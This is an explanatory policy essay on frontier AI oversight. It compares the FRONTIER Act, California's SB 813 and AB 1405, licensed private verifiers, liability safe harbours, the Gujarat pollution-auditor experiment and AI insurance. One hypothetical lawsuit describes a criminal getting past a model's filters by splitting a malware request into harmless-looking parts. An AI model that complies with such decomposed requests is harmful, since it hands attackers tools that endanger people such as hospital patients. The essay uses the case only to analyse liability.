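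The case makes little difference to the FRONTIER Act, which gives the decision to a cabinet member whom presidents have always been able to dismiss. It matters more for the choice between an agency and a court. Federal judges hold office for life, and no theory of presidential power lets the president fire one for refusing to suspend a model. If Congress cannot protect commissioners from dismissal, a judge is the most independent decision-maker it can choose, which may be the best argument for Anthropic's design. However, the judge would know less about AI than any other official in the process.

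CAISI could supply some of the missing knowledge. It has no power to stop a release, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind work with it voluntarily. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* describes a June proposal that would have established the centre in law and given it $300 million over three years. The sponsors' summary of the FRONTIER Act does not mention the centre. Until Congress gives it a legal basis, a Commerce Secretary can reorganise or ignore it, and developers can stop cooperating.

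Since June, developers have had more reason to cooperate. Trump signed an executive order on June 2 that set up a voluntary arrangement under which developers offer the government their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. Anthropic later promised earlier access to its models and safeguards, along with staff and computing power to help the government's testers. This should make CAISI better informed, but it would also make CAISI's work depend partly on resources from a company it tests, much as the FAA depended on Boeing's engineers.

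### The bills in Congress

The export order changed what some legislators wanted. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat who co-chairs his party's House commission on AI, said the order showed the importance of mandatory government reviews of models that affect national security, and that he would support legislation to require them (Simple News Channel, *White House’s Anthropic move jolts Congress back into the AI debate*, 2026). His idea is closer to the FDA's approval of medicines than either bill is. A review before release would avoid the abrupt recall Anthropic's customers experienced, but it would delay safe models along with dangerous ones, and CAISI would need many more people to do the reviews.

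In the Senate, Majority Leader John Thune negotiated a separate bill with Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Semafor reported in September that it might appear within days, and that AI companies and advocacy groups were already commenting on the unpublished text. Disagreements with Anthropic then put the agreement on hold, according to Punchbowl's sources as relayed by Newsquawk. Newsquawk describes the dispute as one between requiring companies to disclose risks and giving Commerce a continuing power to seek injunctions. Some safety groups and Democratic senator Maria Cantwell also objected, but because they wanted the government to have a larger role in reviewing models. Bernie Sanders was planning a stricter bill.

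If Punchbowl's sources are right, a company subject to the proposed law delayed it. That would be influence, but nobody can show that it meets Carpenter and Moss's test for capture until the Senate text is published. Anthropic also knows better than any other company what the government can do with unrestrained powers, because the government had used two of them against it in five months. That experience also gives Anthropic a commercial reason to prefer the slower procedure. Legislators can use what Anthropic knows about the June order without accepting the remedy it proposes.

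None of these proposals had become law by early November, when Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) described Anthropic's text as an early, private draft and one of several competing proposals. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

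## Licensed private verifiers as a third kind of judge

Both federal proposals would rely on evaluators from outside government to warn officials about a dangerous model. The FRONTIER Act calls them independent verification organizations, or IVOs, and California passed its own law on IVOs in September 2026. An IVO can examine safeguards before harm occurs, as a regulator does, but it is a private body, usually paid by the developer it assesses. Its influence depends largely on how much weight a court must give its conclusions.

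### From regulatory markets to protection in court

Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and the law professor Gillian Hadfield proposed "regulatory markets" for AI in 2019 and developed the idea in "Regulatory Markets: The Future of AI Governance" (2023). They thought governments were too slow and lacked the expertise to write technical rules for AI. Instead, a government would set the outcomes, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and license private regulators to achieve them. Every AI company would have to hire a licensed regulator but could choose which one. The regulators would compete to find better and cheaper methods, and the government could withdraw the licence of any that failed.

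Licensing private verifiers works best where the government can measure the outcome. It can count car crashes every month, but it cannot tell from a year without an AI catastrophe whether a verifier has kept the risk low.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) made the scheme voluntary and added protection from some tort claims as a reward for joining. A developer could ask a government-authorised private body to certify that it met a heightened standard of care. Nobody could then sue the developer in tort over a customer's misuse of its models, though civil rights and consumer protection law would still apply. Because developers now change individual models almost weekly, the private body would assess the whole company, including models used only internally.

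Ball wanted several such bodies to compete on cost, technical standards and ways of checking compliance. The reward for certification is valuable only if developers fear lawsuits over misuse. A developer that expects to win those lawsuits, because a criminal's act often breaks the chain of causation, has little reason to pay for certification.

### One lawsuit under two rules

Suppose a criminal gets a certified model to write malicious software by splitting the job into harmless-looking requests. The software disables the machines in an intensive care unit, and a patient dies. Her family sues the developer for negligence. Their expert will testify that two competitors' filters catch split requests, and the family suspects the developer's engineers had warned managers about the gap.

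Under a full safe harbour, the developer shows the judge that its certificate was valid on the day of the attack and that a customer misused the model. The judge then dismisses the case without considering whether the filter was good enough, probably before the family has seen any internal emails. The family can win only by showing that the protection does not apply, for instance because the model attacked the hospital by itself. In his newsletter, Ball also made exceptions for reckless, deceitful and grossly negligent developers. If the family is allowed to search the company's records for evidence of recklessness, the developer loses much of the benefit of an early dismissal.

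Under a rebuttable presumption, the court assumes that the certified developer took reasonable care unless the family proves otherwise. The case continues to discovery, and the family can use the emails and the competitors' filters to persuade a jury.

This presumption may protect developers less than it seems to. A plaintiff in a negligence case already has to prove carelessness, so a presumption that ordinary evidence can overcome leaves the burden of proof where it was. It might still influence jurors if the judge tells them about it. It would matter more in Californian suits over a product's design, if the statute covered those, because the manufacturer often has to justify the design in such cases. A legislature that wanted to protect developers more could require plaintiffs to overcome the presumption with "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard than "more likely than not".

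### What California enacted

SB 813 initially resembled Ball's proposal. Fathom, where Ball was a fellow, sponsored it, and an early draft gave the developer of a certified model a legal presumption in civil suits, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*. The bill Governor Newsom signed on September 9, 2026 has no such presumption. Its text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from an AI model if the auditor followed a standard identified under the law. SB 1047 had used nearly the same words about its four factors.

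In the hospital case, the jury would therefore hear about the audit and decide how much it proved. The clause applies whatever the audit found, so the family could rely on an audit that criticised the filter. A developer could probably use a favourable audit in its defence even without SB 813. The clause mainly stops either side from claiming that the audit is irrelevant or that it settles the case.

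No developer has to hire an IVO, and failing to meet a standard does not by itself make a developer liable. The Government Operations Agency has until January 1, 2028, to publish its criteria for designating IVOs. The agency will consider whether each applicant has enough expertise and independence. Each applicant will propose its own tests and metrics, so two IVOs could reach different conclusions about the same safeguard.

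The June draft would have created a seven-member state commission to write standards for judging whether precautions were adequate and the remaining risk appropriate, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for a July hearing. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough about every field that uses AI. The signed law has no commission and sets no level of safety.

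Newsom signed a companion bill on the same day. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from January 1, 2029, anyone who sells or carries out AI audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law must join a state registry. Under SB 53, auditors would mostly check whether a frontier developer had followed its own protocol, not whether the protocol was adequate.

Registered auditors may not audit their own work or assign anyone to an audit who held a relevant job at the audited company in the previous 12 months. Their staff may not seek a job at that company during the audit, but can accept one the day after it ends. An earlier version of the bill would have made them wait 12 months.

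### Section 5 of the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, a US House bill, would make outside checks compulsory. Section 4 covers an audit of compliance, and section 5 covers an IVO's assessment of adequacy, which is harder and would apply only to the biggest companies.

| | Large developers | Very large developers |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue over three years | More than $50 million | More than $5 billion |
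| Spending on AI development over three years | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
| Check | Compliance audit by a qualified third party | The same audit, plus an adequacy assessment by a licensed IVO |
| Frequency | Every year | Assessment reports at least every six months |

An IVO would have to decide whether a developer had reduced catastrophic risk enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh it, given the size and likelihood of each. Under the Hand formula, a court instead considers one precaution at a time.

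Suppose a model brings benefits worth $100 billion a year and has a 1 percent yearly chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, an expected loss of $10 billion a year. It passes the bill's test easily. If a safeguard costing $50 million would halve the risk, it would prevent $5 billion in expected damage, so a developer that omitted it would be negligent under the Hand formula. The model would still pass the bill's test without the safeguard, so the developer could satisfy its IVO and lose in court. A less useful model might fail the test even after its developer had taken every sensible precaution, because the remaining risk could still outweigh the benefits.

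The test also lets a model pose more risk the more useful it is. IVOs would need to forecast economic and scientific benefits as well as attacks, and the developer, which knows the most about its own product, has an incentive to supply optimistic figures. The Under Secretary for AI Security could limit these problems by setting minimum requirements for protocols and assessments.

If an IVO finds a weakness, the developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or will do about it. The IVO then has seven days to give its opinion of the response, which the developer must pass on to the Under Secretary. The bill fines developers up to $1 million a day for refusing access or failing to file reports, but it does not list leaving the weakness in place as a violation. Regulations would have to say when corrective action is mandatory. Otherwise, a developer could accept bad reviews indefinitely,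 unless the danger became so imminent that the Commerce Secretary could suspend the model.

Under the bill, an IVO's approval of a developer's safeguards does not protect the developer in court. The developer must publish each assessment with sensitive details removed, so both it and anyone who sues it could cite the findings.

### Who checks the verifier

The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if it lost its independence, ignored its own assessment plan or used obsolete methods. An IVO would also lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it could show that it had reported the weakness and recommended a sufficient remedy, and that the developer was at fault for not adopting it. This rule gives IVOs a good reason to report problems, though perhaps also to pad their reports with minor ones. But officials may not learn that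 an assessment was wrong until a disaster happens.

They could find out sooner only if the Under Secretary ordered a new assessment to see whether another IVO reached the same result. The bill allows the Under Secretary to do this at any time but does not require it.

Courts would have very little control over IVOs. The bill gives a licensed IVO immunity from claims over a catastrophe involving a model it assessed, except for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct. Someone who lost only property could not sue the IVO. Other victims would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. The bill takes its definition of wilful misconduct from a law that protects makers of vaccines and other emergency medicines, and that definition requires an intention to achieve a wrongful purpose. Victims could not demand the IVO's documents until a judge had refused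 to dismiss the case, so they would have to describe deliberate wrongdoing before seeing the emails most likely to reveal it.

There is a good argument for giving IVOs some protection from liability. No small organisation could pay for a catastrophe, and without immunity the most careful evaluators might refuse the work. A cap on damages would address that concern while keeping some pressure on them to be careful. The bill as written instead treats an honest but careless IVO the same as a thorough one until the Under Secretary intervenes.

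Courts can review whether a private certifier did its job properly, as they did in a European medical device case. The German company TÜV Rheinland certified the quality system of PIP, a French manufacturer that secretly filled breast implants with industrial silicone. TÜV announced its visits in advance, and PIP hid the evidence. In 2017 the EU's highest court held that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise inspections, but had to act on signs that a device might break the rules. A Paris appeals court found TÜV negligent in 2021. Under the FRONTIER Act's immunity, victims of a catastrophe could not bring a similar claim against an IVO.

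### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on whether payment affects a private verifier's honesty comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state's pollution regulator had required certain factories to choose and pay private auditors, who measured emissions three times a year and reported the results.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year test of an alternative. J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India* describes the design. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants in the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat to a new system, and the other 240 stayed under the old one. In the new system, they assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers went back to a random 20 percent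 of the audited sites and repeated the measurements with the same equipment. In the second year, auditors also received a bonus for accuracy, according to 3ie (2019), an organisation that funds evaluations of development programmes.

Auditors under the old system tended to report emissions just below the legal limit. They reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a harmful air pollutant, when the true figure was 59 percent, according to a summary on the blog gulzar05 (2015). Under the new system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to submit a false reading, and the plants cut their emissions by 28 percent, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

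The trial changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from the payment method and how much from the repeat measurements. It also tested a simpler task than assessing a frontier developer, because a second engineer can measure the same chimney, whereas honest experts may disagree about whether a safeguard is strong enough. Repeat checks could expose an IVO that invented a test result more easily than one that was merely lenient. The findings therefore apply more directly to compliance audits than to judgements of adequacy.

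| | Reformed system in Gujarat | California's laws | FRONTIER Act, for IVOs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the verifier | Random assignment | The developer | The developer |
| Payment | Fixed fee from a central pool | Market rate from the developer | Left to regulations |
| Repeat checks | Random 20 percent | None required | If the Under Secretary orders one |
| Incentive for accuracy | Bonus in the second year | Possible loss of designation or registration | Possible loss of licence |

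California's SB 813 forbids payments that depend on the result, and the FRONTIER Act does the same for compliance audits. These rules stop a developer from openly buying a favourable report, but not from replacing a strict verifier with a lenient one the following year. Gujarat's reform removed that option by taking the choice of auditor away from factories.

Taking away developers' choice of IVO would also undermine Hadfield and Clark's original idea, in which private regulators improve by competing for customers. As a compromise, IVOs could compete for licences on the quality of their methods, and the government could then assign them to developers. Developers would lose some control over who saw their secrets, but the bill already lets them impose reasonable security rules on an IVO.

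In 2024 Anthropic opposed state control over the contents of safety protocols, but by June 2026 it was calling for compulsory outside evaluation. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, its proposal includes government or pooled funding so that evaluators need not depend on any one developer. That would bring the American system closer to Gujarat's reformed one.

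### Too few assessors and too few clients

Business groups opposing AB 1405 described the AI auditing industry as "virtually non-existent", without agreed standards or the resources for complex audits. Supporters reply that few companies will train assessors until a law creates work for them. The FRONTIER Act would let an IVO subcontract parts of an assessment to specialists, such as biological weapons experts, while remaining responsible for the whole. Developers would not need an IVO until a year after the Under Secretary had licensed one with room for new clients. They would therefore not have to hire an IVO when none was available, but a shortage of qualified applicants could postpone the assessments indefinitely.

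The small number of clients may be the more lasting problem. An auditor in Gujarat could lose one factory as a client and find another. If five IVOs each serve one of five frontier developers, an IVO that loses its client loses all its income from this work. If a single IVO serves all five, being strict with one developer puts less of its income at risk, but officials will hesitate to revoke the only licence. The bill would require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on how many IVOs exist and how independent they are.

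Critics also worry that verification will favour established companies, which can spread its cost over more customers and have more staff to help write the standards. SB 813 requires the state's working groups to include engineers from competing AI companies, along with safety experts. TechNet, a trade association, warned that Ohio and Connecticut were considering different schemes, so a developer might have to satisfy several sets of standards. That would be hardest on smaller firms.

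Both laws limit this advantage. California's IVOs are optional, and the federal assessment would apply only to companies with billions of dollars in revenue. Those thresholds depend on a company's size, not on how dangerous its models are. A developer that had spent $9 billion on AI could avoid the adequacy assessment even if its model were as dangerous as a larger competitor's. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them.

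### Insurers

An insurer also judges safety measures when it decides whether to cover a company and at what price. Unlike an immune IVO, it loses money if it is too lenient. The Hartford Steam Boiler company began insuring boilers in 1866 and sent engineers to inspect them, because preventing an explosion was cheaper than paying for one. An AI insurer could offer a lower premium to a developer that kept its most dangerous tests on disconnected computers.

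Boilers exploded often enough for insurers to learn which ones were dangerous. Insurers have no similar history of AI catastrophes to learn from, and some have preferred to avoid the risk. Since January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, has offered them wording that excludes harm from generative AI.

An insurer also has no financial reason to prevent losses beyond the amount it has agreed to pay. If it covers $1 billion of a possible $50 billion loss, it gains nothing from preventing the other $49 billion. It considers only losses for which a court might hold the developer liable, so a full safe harbour for misuse would remove much of its reason to check the safeguards.
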